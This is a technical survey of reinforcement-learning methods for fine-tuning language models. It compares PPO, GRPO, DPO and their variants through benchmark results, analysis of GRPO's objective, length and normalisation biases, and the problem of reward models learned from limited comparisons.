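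GRPO can give finer credit if a reward model grades each step of a solution. The program normalises the step scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. If a solution's three steps have normalised scores of 0.5, 0.8 and −1.2, the tokens in those steps get advantages of 0.1, −0.4 and −1.2. Shao and colleagues found that this worked better than scoring only the final result on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. It requires a reward model that can judge individual steps, which ordinary comparisons of whole responses don't provide.

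### Tests with checkable answers

The DeepSeek-R1 supplement compares PPO and GRPO on the MATH task, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active at a time. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, but nearly matched GRPO with λ at 1. The supplement plots these results without giving exact scores.

At λ = 1, the value network serves only as a baseline, as the group mean does in GRPO. The experiment therefore suggests that most of PPO's deficit came from errors in the value network. DeepSeek's case for GRPO is mainly practical, since PPO needed extra tuning and an extra network to perform about as well.

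Three other projects used rewards that a program could check. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 250 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trained models to call software tools for requests in different languages, and gave both algorithms the same reward and training budget.

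| Test | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, shorter context | 5.6 (standard), 41.9 (repaired value network) | 35.8 |
| AIME, longer context | 48.8 (repaired value network) | 38.9 |
| Countdown, reward out of 1 | 0.567 | 0.575 |
| Tool use, arguments in the right language | 72.6 | 81.2 |
| Tool use, whole call correct | 58.4 | 66.9 |

On AIME, standard PPO failed badly, but PPO beat GRPO after the value network repairs described in the previous section. This advantage was largely confined to mathematics. With the longer context, GRPO scored 49.4 and the repaired PPO 48.8 on a test of science questions, and the two scored almost the same on programming.

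Yue and colleagues at ByteDance, some of whom also worked on the repaired PPO, later reached 60 on AIME with a method that uses a value network. They report 5 for standard PPO, 47 for DeepSeek's GRPO model, and 50 for DAPO, an improved variant of GRPO. Their method's score fell to 11 when they didn't train the value network in advance. But they also changed the clipping range and added direct imitation of correct answers, so we can't tell how much of the lead over GRPO comes from the value network. DeepSeek's figure also comes from a separate project with undisclosed training data.

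Each company found that the method it had developed worked better, but their results are compatible. PPO does badly on long reasoning with its usual settings, but it can equal or beat GRPO after enough work on the value network. The result also varies with the task, since the gap was small on Countdown and larger on tool use.

### Tests with preference rewards

Direct comparisons of PPO and GRPO on preference rewards are scarcer. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) tried to reduce social bias in two small models, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Their reward model learned from choices rather than checkable answers, though language models made the choices instead of people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet took turns picking the most and least biased sentences in 9,000 sets of four. A statistical method related to Bradley-Terry turned these choices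 into scores between 0 and 1, and a network with 0.1 billion parameters learned to predict those scores.

Reddy and colleagues then trained each policy for three passes over about 21,000 prompts, with four responses per prompt for GRPO. BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts measure the toxicity of open-ended text, so lower scores are better. BBQ measures how often a model correctly answers that a question cannot be settled instead of guessing from a stereotype.

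| Model and test | Before | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, BOLD | 0.0293 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| Phi-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.0282 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
| Phi-2, BBQ | 27.5% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.2, BOLD | 0.0169 | 0.0168 | 0.0125 |
| Llama 3.2, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.0368 | 0.0379 | 0.0276 |
| Llama 3.2, BBQ | 48.7% | 48.7% | 47.2% |

GRPO's lead on Phi-2 was statistically significant on all three tests. GRPO also lowered toxicity when the researchers used a reward model trained on human annotations instead, so the result doesn't depend entirely on language models as judges. On Llama, GRPO reduced toxicity but slightly worsened the BBQ score.

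Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's value network, whose error fell only from 0.25 to 0.21 during training. The number of responses is another likely cause. With two responses per prompt instead of four, GRPO scored 0.0243 on BOLD, 0.0242 on RealToxicityPrompts and 27.8% on BBQ, which is only slightly better than PPO on toxicity and worse on BBQ. With eight responses, GRPO's scores improved further, to 0.0124, 0.0115 and 37.8%. Larger groups also require more generated text and computation, so these comparisons don't show which method performs better for the same amount of computation. All the methods used the same learning rate, which may not have suited PPO, since PPO barely changed Llama.

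Low toxicity is also an incomplete measure of quality. Given a comment claiming there was a jihadist in the White House, the GRPO model generated a reply about having a friend who used to be in the US Army. The reply is harmless but hardly responds to the comment.

*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) used a reward model to score the helpfulness of chatbot replies. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, with four responses per prompt and three random seeds for each method. GRPO reached an average reward of 0.236 with a divergence of 0.778 from the reference policy, while PPO reached 0.211 with a divergence of 0.434.

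That comparison is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves, because PPO had a penalty for leaving the reference policy and GRPO had none. Under either method, a policy that can move further from the reference is likely to earn more reward. The difference in reward was also smaller than the standard deviation between PPO runs, 0.046. A fairer test would compare the two at the same divergence from the reference policy and have people judge the responses, since the reward model used to train both policies also produced their final scores.

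Some newer work with preference rewards omits standard PPO. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GRPO as the baseline for DPPO, a method that limits the size of updates differently. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, DPPO raised the learned reward faster and to a higher level than GRPO on both policies tested.

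## Does GRPO maximise the same objective as PPO?

In its standard form, GRPO does not maximise the regularised average reward. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so it follows the gradient of that objective, apart from the effects of clipping and errors in the value network. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which discards their scale. It also moves the penalty into the loss, which changes the divergence that the policy minimises.

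### Where GRPO settles

Vojnovic and Yun worked out which policies GRPO would leave unchanged. They call a policy stationary if it maximises GRPO's objective when the groups are sampled from it. They ignore clipping, which has no effect when updates are small enough. They also treat a whole response as one action, leave out the division by response length, and let the policy assign any probabilities to the responses that π_ref can give.

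Let A(y) be the average advantage of response y when the other G − 1 responses in its group come from π. Maximising with a Lagrange multiplier, as for π*, gives

(1 − A(y)/β) π(y) = π_ref(y)

Vojnovic and Yun subtract the policy's average advantage from A(y), but that average is zero because the advantages in every group sum to zero. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β)

This is a fixed-point condition rather than an explicit formula, because A(y) depends on π. As good responses become more common, the group average becomes harder for them to beat.

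The standard optimum multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β), while GRPO multiplies it by 1/(1 − A/β). The two factors are close only when r/β and A/β are near zero. When both ratios are 0.9, the standard factor is 2.5 and GRPO's is 10. When both are −4, the standard factor is 0.02 and GRPO's is 0.2, so GRPO suppresses bad responses less.

### How the penalty changes direction

GRPO's penalty term, k = u − log u − 1 with u = π_ref/π, is an unbiased estimate of KL(π‖π_ref), but its gradient is a biased estimate of that divergence's gradient. A policy can reduce the divergence by lowering k for the responses it gives, or by giving responses with high k less often. Training holds the sampled responses fixed and differentiates only k, so the gradient omits the second effect.

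The gradient of −log u is ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The gradient of u is −(π_ref/π)∇log π, and its average is

−Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y)

which is exactly the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that the restraint on the policy is therefore accidental. It comes entirely from the u − 1 part, whose purpose was to reduce noise. Multiplying that part by any number leaves the estimate correct on average but multiplies the restraint by the same number. Multiplying it by zero removes the restraint altogether.

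Tang and Munos combined this penalty with a reward in small experiments where they could calculate the optimum. The policy converged to the optimum for KL(π_ref‖π), and larger samples did not bring it closer to π*.

For responses longer than one token, GRPO calculates the penalty token by token and ignores each token's effect on the text that follows. It also averages over text sampled from π, whereas KL(π_ref‖π) for whole responses averages over text sampled from π_ref. Tang and Munos conclude that the result is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. Vojnovic and Yun's condition is therefore exact for one-token answers but only a guide for longer ones.

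### Groups of two count wins

In a group of two responses, the mean reward is halfway between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is half the gap between them. The better response therefore always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one gets −1, so A(y) is the probability that y beats another response from the policy minus the probability that it loses. GRPO then maximises pairwise wins, regardless of the size of the reward gap. Vojnovic and Yun note that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against another policy, has the same reward term up to constants.

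Take a prompt with only two possible answers. The reference policy gives the better one a probability of 0.2, and β is 0.5. Write p for its probability under the stationary policy. In a group of two, the better answer wins whenever the other response is the worse answer, so A = 1 − p. The condition becomes

(1 − (1 − p)/0.5) × p = 0.2

and its solution is p = 0.65. In a very large group, the better answer's advantage is √((1 − p)/p), and the solution is p = 0.87. The size of the reward gap appears in neither calculation.

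| Objective | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularised reward | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 means a judge would prefer the better answer 52% of the time. The standard objective barely changes the policy for such a gap, but GRPO more than triples the better answer's probability.

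Smaller values of β make the difference larger. Vojnovic and Yun show that the better answer's probability is at least 1 − β with groups of two and at least 1/(1 + β²) with very large groups, however unlikely the answer was under the reference policy. At β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, these minimums are 0.96 and 0.998. With the same β, a reward gap of 0.01 and a reference probability of 0.2, the standard objective would give the better answer a probability of 0.24.

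These minimums describe where training would end, but not how quickly it would get there. GRPO still can't reinforce an answer too rare to be sampled.

### Two changes that restore the standard objective

The first change is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, which leaves the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, so the size of differences in reward matters again. The second is to multiply the penalty k by the probability ratio π/π_old. The ratio equals 1 at the first step, but its gradient adds the policy's effect on which responses are sampled, which the original penalty's gradient leaves out. Vojnovic and Yun show that together these changes give an objective like that of standard RLHF.

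The same two-answer example shows what each change does by itself with very large groups:

| Version of GRPO | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Corrected penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both changes | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement comes from dropping the standard deviation. Correcting only the penalty makes the result worse here, because dividing the rewards by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it. As the policy concentrates on one answer, the standard deviation shrinks, and so does the penalty's effective weight. GRPO's original penalty grows fast enough to stop the policy from concentrating further, but the corrected one doesn't at this β.

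A small discrepancy remains with small groups. The group mean includes each response's own reward, which multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 1/G. This is equivalent to multiplying β by G/(G − 1), which doubles β for groups of two but raises it by less than 2% for groups of 64. RLOO avoids this discrepancy by leaving each response's own reward out of the mean.

PPO implementations also divide advantages by a standard deviation, but this doesn't change the balance between the reward model's score and the penalty. PPO's reward already includes both, so the division rescales them by the same number.

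### Does the penalty's gradient matter in practice?

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with different forms of the KL penalty. They used RLOO's advantages, which are not divided by the standard deviation of the rewards as GRPO's are.

| Estimate of the divergence | Subtracted from the reward, as in PPO | Added to the loss, as in GRPO |
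|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Correct gradient; stable | Gradient averages to zero; often unstable |
| k | Wrong gradient; training collapsed | Wrong gradient; stable |

Both stable versions worked, but PPO's worked better. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher with PPO's version than with GRPO's on mathematics, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not in the training data. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. These are relative improvements, not percentage points.

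Shah and colleagues recommend the correct gradient as the default, and their results support this for checkable answers. But the same β does not restrain the policy equally under the two penalties, and lower values of β gave higher scores in both versions. Part of PPO's advantage could therefore come from weaker restraint. Comparing the versions at their own best β, or comparing policies at equal divergence, would separate the effect of restraint from that of the gradient.

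### Long bad answers get a weaker penalty

GRPO also departs from the policy gradient by dividing by response length, a step that Vojnovic and Yun's analysis leaves out. The correct gradient sums the contributions of all the tokens in a response, but GRPO averages them, so each token in a long response gets less weight.

GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length, so it penalises each token less in a long bad answer than in a short one. If two bad answers both have an advantage of −1, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the first and −0.001 in the second. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Beyond KL Divergence* that it can make incorrect responses progressively longer during training. Among good answers, the bias favours short ones.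 In RLHF, it adds to any preference for length in the reward model.

Unequal weights also affect text that the responses share. If all the responses in a group start with the same words, those words give no evidence about which response is better. With equal weights, their updates cancel because the advantages sum to zero. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that they generally don't cancel when the weights differ. Suppose a good response has 100 tokens and an advantage of 1.41, and a bad one has 400 tokens and an advantage of −1.41. Each shared opening token then gets a net weight of 1.41/100 − 1.41/400 ≈ 0.0106, so GRPO reinforces the opening because the better response is shorter.

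Sullivan and Koller prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO implicitly gives credit to individual steps. When some responses in a group share an opening, the shared tokens receive the combined credit of those responses. An opening that usually leads to good answers therefore gains probability, even though GRPO has no value network. They also find that unequal numbers of responses per step can distort this credit and hinder learning.

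Because of this cancellation, the rewards contribute exactly zero to the value of GRPO's loss at the first step on each batch, however good or bad the responses are. Fontana and colleagues therefore advise against using the loss to measure training progress.

### Near-ties count as much as clear wins

If a group's rewards are 1.98, 2, 2 and 2.02, the probability under the Bradley-Terry model that the best response is preferred to the worst is 51%. If the rewards are 1, 2, 2 and 3, the probability is 88%. GRPO makes the same update for both groups because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

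This is a particular problem with learned reward models. An automatic check gives equally correct answers the same reward, so GRPO ignores a group of them. A reward model almost never gives exactly equal scores, so a group of equally good responses still produces a full-sized update based on tiny scoring errors. Because the reward model is frozen, it makes the same error each time it scores the same text. If the errors follow a pattern, such as a slight preference for bullet points, more training will reinforce it.

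Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt matters. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is smallest for very easy and very hard prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that GRPO therefore gives the largest advantages on prompts the policy almost always or almost never gets right, at the expense of those it gets right half the time.

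Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to the rarer outcome in a group, but a lopsided group as a whole still has less influence than an evenly split one. If one of eight responses is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If four are correct, every advantage is 1 or −1. The absolute values add up to 5.3 in the first group and 8 in the second. Without the division, they would add up to 1.75 and 4, so dividing narrows the difference between prompts.

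According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with large groups and right-or-wrong rewards maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p) across prompts, where p is the policy's success rate on a prompt, instead of the average of p itself. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. A small improvement on a prompt with a 1% success rate therefore raises the objective about five times as much as the same improvement on a prompt the policy solves half the time.

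Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Liu and colleagues call it a bias and remove it. Other analyses cited in *Three Operations* treat the division as a way of adapting the step size to each prompt. A developer who cares most about hard problems might want the extra weight. The case for keeping the division is weaker for reward-model scores, because a small spread often means the responses are about equally good, not that the prompt is hard.

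### Are group advantages biased?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, which applies even without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO learns nothing from groups whose rewards are all equal, and in the remaining groups the mean reward is a biased estimate of the policy's success rate.

For example, suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly 5% of the time and GRPO samples eight responses. About two-thirds of groups contain no correct answer. In the remaining groups, the average success rate is 15%, three times the policy's true rate, so the baseline is too high and correct answers get too little credit. On easy prompts the bias is reversed, and wrong answers get too small a penalty. Yang and colleagues consider prompts with success rates spread evenly below 25%, and exclude groups whose responses are all correct or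 all wrong. They prove that with groups of up to eight responses, more than 78% of the advantages on these prompts are too low.

The bias disappears when all groups are included, and uninformative groups contribute nothing to the gradient whether or not the program discards them. Without division by the standard deviation, the average update over all groups is 1 − 1/G times the correct policy gradient, so it points in the right direction. Training therefore still optimises the right objective, even though individual advantages in the remaining groups are biased.

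Yang and colleagues propose tracking the policy's recent success rate and giving more weight to hard prompts. This improved GRPO and several of its variants on five mathematics benchmarks. This is evidence that hard prompts should get more weight in mathematics, but it does not show that the original gradient was wrong. Liu and colleagues' proposal to remove the standard deviation has the opposite effect, reducing the relative weight of hard prompts.

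The problem also matters less for RLHF with a scalar reward model, since exact ties are rare. Yang and colleagues extend their result to continuous rewards, but only if training skips groups whose scores are too close together.

### What the optimiser does to rewards and clipping

Most projects train with AdamW, an optimiser that sets the size of each step by dividing a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Fontana and colleagues prove that, because of this scaling, multiplying every reward by the same number has almost no effect when there is no divergence penalty. With a penalty, the scale of the rewards matters because it changes the balance between reward and divergence.

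This affects how easily developers can switch between versions of GRPO. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the standard deviation can shrink the advantages by nearly a factor of 3 for groups of eight, while dropping the division by length increases the loss by a factor of about 1,000 to 30,000. If β is zero, AdamW compensates for most of such a change. Otherwise, the old β no longer has the same effect, and the developer has to tune it again.

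AdamW's running average of gradients also weakens clipping. Once a token's ratio leaves the permitted range, clipping removes its gradient, but the average still contains earlier gradients and keeps moving the policy in the same direction. Fontana and colleagues show that this can carry the policy well outside the range when training takes several steps on one batch. PPO uses the same clipping rule and usually the same kind of optimiser, so it should have the same problem. Training with one step per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, avoids the problem because clipping never takes effect.

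### Repairs and what each one fixes

The best-known variants of GRPO change different parts of the formula, as Fontana and colleagues' comparison shows:

| Method | Divides token updates by | Divides by standard deviation | Probability ratio | Divergence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each response's length | Yes | Per token | k |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant | No | Per token | k |
| DAPO | Total tokens in the group | Yes | Per token | None |
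| GSPO | Each response's length | Yes | Per response | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Each response's length | No | Per token | k times the ratio |

Liu and colleagues propose a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes the length bias and the reweighting of prompts. The result then depends on the size of the reward gap again. The penalty still has the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), so in the two-answer example with a gap of 2, Dr. GRPO would give the better answer a probability of 0.81, compared with 0.93 under PPO's objective.

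DAPO, from ByteDance, gives every token in a group the same weight, so a long bad answer gets a larger total penalty than a short one. It also uses separate upper and lower clipping limits and keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer (Pang, Kong and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning Curriculum*). With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, so a higher upper limit lets the probability of rare tokens increase further.

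According to OpenTrain's *GRPO for Reasoning-Model Post-Training*, the DAPO team's first run with plain GRPO scored 30 on AIME, which they attributed to a loss of variety, noisy rewards and instability. DAPO reached 50, but it made several changes at once and was trained on problems with checkable answers. One change was to filter out groups of answers that all receive the same reward, which would do little with reward-model scores because they rarely tie. DAPO also drops the KL penalty, a safeguard that matters more when the reward comes from a fallible model.

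GRPO assigns a reward to a whole response but corrects and clips each token separately. GSPO addresses this mismatch by using the geometric mean of the token probability ratios. If four tokens have ratios of 1.3, 0.9, 1 and 1, GRPO may clip the first and keep the rest, while GSPO gives the response a single ratio of 1.04 and keeps or clips all four tokens together. "Group Sequence Policy Optimization", the paper that introduced GSPO, reports that this makes large-scale training more stable. GSPO does not remove the length and standard deviation biases.

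DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, makes both of the changes that Vojnovic and Yun describe. The blogger jianyuh (2025) explains in *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* that the old penalty could produce unbounded gradients when the policy gave a token far less probability than the reference policy did. If a token is 1,000 times less likely under π than under the reference policy, the old penalty pushes its probability up with a weight of about 1,000, while the corrected penalty uses a weight of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. V3.2 still divides by response length and applies the penalty token by token, so its updates do not exactly follow the gradient of the regularised average reward.

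An objective more faithful to the standard one does not necessarily give better scores. Yuan and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics and replaced Dr. GRPO's KL penalty with the squared difference between the two policies' token probabilities. Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.7%. Their test covers only one small model and uses checkable answers. The case for the standard objective in RLHF depends on how it balances an imperfect reward against the reference policy, which a mathematics benchmark does not measure.

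## What is lost when no new comparisons are collected?

A reward model will score any response the policy writes, but its training comparisons only give information about the kinds of response that judges saw. Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the responses a given policy produces. Fine-tuning moves the policy towards kinds of response the judges didn't see, so a dataset that covers the reference policy well can cover the tuned policy badly.

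Fine-tuning can move the policy very far from the starting model. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's early work on Claude, where the tuned policy's responses were, on average, more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times as likely under that policy as under the starting model. They think a dataset collected before such a shift is unlikely to be enough to learn the best policy.

### A rare response that wins by luck

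Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A's true score is 1, and B's and C's are 0. The reference policy nearly always gives A or B, so judges compare those two 1,000 times, and A wins 731 times, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The policy rarely gives C, so judges compare it with A only three times. C wins two of those comparisons, which would happen by chance about 16% of the time.

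The best-fitting scores reproduce these results exactly. A scores ln(731/269) = 1.00 higher than B, and C scores ln(2/1) = 0.69 higher than A, so the reward model ranks C first. The table shows the policies that maximise the regularised average reward under these scores.

| | A | B | C | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Fitted score | 1.00 | 0 | 1.69 | |
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
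| Tuned policy, β = 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Tuned policy, β = 0.1 | 0.05 | under 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

At β = 1, the penalty keeps C rare and the policy improves. At β = 0.1, which is still five times InstructGPT's value, the policy outputs C 95% of the time and is far worse than before training.

Comparing A with B another million times would not help. Adding more varied responses can even make things worse if each is compared only a few times. If 100 rare responses like C were each compared with A three times, about 18 would win at least twice. About two would win all three, and no finite score would fit their results best. Training favours the highest-scoring responses, so it tends to reinforce those that won by chance.

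Real reward models generalise from features, so C best represents a kind of response, such as a reply in verse. If judges rarely saw that kind, the model scores it mostly by its resemblance to other responses in the data, which may be a poor guide.

### Pessimism about thin evidence

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses this problem for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. With n comparisons, the error in the fitted weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), but only along the directions in which the compared responses differed. If no pair differed in some feature, the comparisons contain no information about its weight.

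So the fitted weights can be accurate in this sense and still produce a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any number of comparisons, there are problems where always choosing the highest-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average.

Their remedy is pessimism, which lowers a response's score more when the score is more uncertain. In the example, with scores measured from B, the standard error is 0.07 for A and 1.23 for C. Subtracting one standard error leaves A with 0.93 and C with 0.47, so A ranks first again. If the data cover the best policy's responses, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

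Pessimism is hard to apply to language models because nobody has a reliable way to calculate such standard errors for a large neural network. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid the calculation. They choose the reward model that minimises

Bradley-Terry loss + α × J*(r)

where J*(r) is the highest regularised average reward that any policy could get from reward model r. The extra term counts against reward models that promise a lot. Adding a constant to every score would change J* without changing any prediction, so the method first fixes the zero point, for example by making the reference policy's average score zero.

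This works because changing a score makes the recorded choices much less probable when the score is well supported than when it is poorly supported. In the example, only three comparisons involve C, so cutting C's lead over A to zero makes the recorded choices only slightly less probable. With β = 0.1 and α = √1,003, the square root of the number of comparisons, C's lead falls from 0.69 to 0.03, while A's lead over B falls only from 1.00 to 0.92. The policy then gives C 2.5% of the time instead of 95%.

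Mei and colleagues show that the result is the policy that does best under the least favourable reward model that still fits the data reasonably well. They also turn the method into a single loss for training the policy directly. With the zero point above, this loss is the DPO loss plus αβ × KL(π_ref‖π). Their error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, like Zhu and colleagues'. But its constants also depend on how well the data cover the policy that training produces, and nobody knows that coverage in advance.

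In tests on multiple-choice science questions, the method performed consistently well and avoided the overoptimisation that affected other direct methods. The comparisons in these tests paired each correct answer with three wrong ones, so the labels were cleaner than human preferences usually are.

### Can the divergence penalty do the same job?

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* concludes that, with the usual KL penalty, developers can use the best-fitting reward model without pessimism, and the optimal policy for it will be close to the true optimum. The number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the true optimum is proportional to 1/ε, so halving the gap takes only twice as many.

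The proof relies on the ratio between the optimal policy and the reference policy being at most exp(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Data that cover the reference policy therefore also cover, to some extent, every policy that training could produce. The shortfall shrinks faster because it depends on the square of the error in the scores.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Mei and colleagues | *Greedy Sampling* |
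|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | Yes | Yes | No |
| KL penalty in the goal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assumption about the true reward | Weighted sum of known features | Weighted sum of known features | Between 0 and 1, and among a finite set of candidates |
| Responses the data must cover | The best policy's | The best policy's and the trained policy's | The reference policy's |
| Comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε | Proportional to 1/ε² | Proportional to 1/ε² | Proportional to 1/ε, times a factor that explodes as β falls |

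These results are compatible. Zhu and colleagues' failing policy has no penalty and puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. *Greedy Sampling* keeps the penalty and also includes it in the objective used to judge the policy, so the policy it has to match is itself close to the reference.

The last entry in the table matters most in practice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the number of comparisons sufficient to guarantee that the shortfall stays within a given limit contains the factor (6/β) × exp(2/β + 1). This factor is about 120 at β = 1, 80 billion at β = 0.1, and 2 × 10^46 at InstructGPT's β of 0.02. Far fewer comparisons may be enough, but the bound gives no practical guarantee at the values of β that developers use. In the example, too, the error is harmless at β = 1 and ruinous at β = 0.1.

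Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty like InstructGPT's can serve as a form of pessimism. This form is crude because it ignores how many comparisons support a score. Winning 2,000 of 3,000 comparisons with A would be much stronger evidence for C than winning two of three, but the penalty would restrain C equally in both cases.

### New responses, old labels

PPO and DPO can learn from the same fixed comparisons, and the new responses that PPO generates add no human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that it is odd that generating these responses helps, because turning comparisons into a reward model can only lose information and sampling from the policy cannot create any.

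Using PPO instead of DPO does seem to help. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on tasks from dialogue to programming, and PPO did better in every experiment. To do well, PPO needed normalised advantages, large batches and a reference policy that slowly followed the trained one. On competition programming problems, the paper's 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts, compared with 16.4% for DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. This result shows how strong PPO can be, but it does not measure PPO's lead over DPO because AlphaCode was not trained with DPO.

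*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods across many preference datasets and evaluations, and also varied the reward model and the prompts used in PPO training. It notes that DPO needs less computation, runs faster and is easier to engineer. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh's *Humanline* (2025) cites both studies as evidence that training on fresh responses can reach better performance, but takes more computation and is less stable.

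*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found in a series of controlled experiments that neither the coverage nor the quality of the stored data could convincingly explain the gap on its own. Coverage was a plausible explanation because new responses cover what the current policy writes. The experiments also found that policies trained on stored pairs were better at telling which of two responses was preferred, while policies trained on their own responses were better at writing good ones.

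### Probability that escapes from the stored pairs

One explanation for PPO's advantage is that DPO does not control the probability of responses outside the dataset. Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses. The reference policy gives the first two half the time each and never gives the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between these two responses' probabilities. The loss is therefore just as low for a policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% as for one that always gives the first. The regularised average reward rules out the third response, because giving it any probability makes KL(π‖π_ref) infinite.

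Xu and colleagues prove that, in the idealised case, every policy PPO can reach also minimises DPO's loss, but DPO's loss has other minimisers that PPO cannot reach. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes about unseen responses, but PPO's penalty reduced their effect.

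The three-response example is extreme, since it needs a judge who never errs and scores without limit. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can fail under milder conditions. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as a response's reward. Suppose this reward is just 0.01 too low for both responses that the reference policy gives. At β = 0.1, each then has exp(−0.1) = 0.905 times its correct probability, and the remaining 9.5% can go to a response that the reference policy never gives.

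The loss cannot prevent this because measuring KL(π‖π_ref) requires samples from the policy, and the stored pairs were not sampled from it. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs data covering every response any policy might give, whereas RLHF with a bounded reward model needs to cover only policies within a certain divergence of π_ref. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, that divergence is at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.02, the bound is 100 nats, so even the weaker condition can be hard to meet.

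HyPO tests this explanation by adding a penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) to DPO, estimated from fresh responses. It has no reward model, and nobody scores the fresh responses. The table shows results on summaries of Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4.

| Policy | Method | Win rate | KL(π‖π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
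| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The fresh responses carried no labels, so the improvement came entirely from controlling the divergence. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, HyPO also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, by 30.7% to 28.4%. On the Reddit summaries, however, HyPO won less often than PPO had in earlier work, so control of the divergence probably explains only part of PPO's advantage.

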